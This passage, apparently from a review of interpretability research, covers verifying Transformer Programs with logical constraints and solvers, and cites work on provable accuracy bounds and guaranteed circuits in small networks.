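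The gap between program and network is much smaller for Transformer Programs, because the extracted code performs the same steps as the final discrete network. Lee and colleagues translate such a network and its task into logical constraints and use a solver to look for an input that violates them. They confirm any mistake it finds by running the Python program on that input. If the solver finds none, someone still has to show that the constraints describe the program accurately.

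For ordinary networks, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* cites Gross and colleagues, who prove limits on a network's accuracy, and Hadad and colleagues, who find circuits with guarantees. So far, these methods work only on small models.
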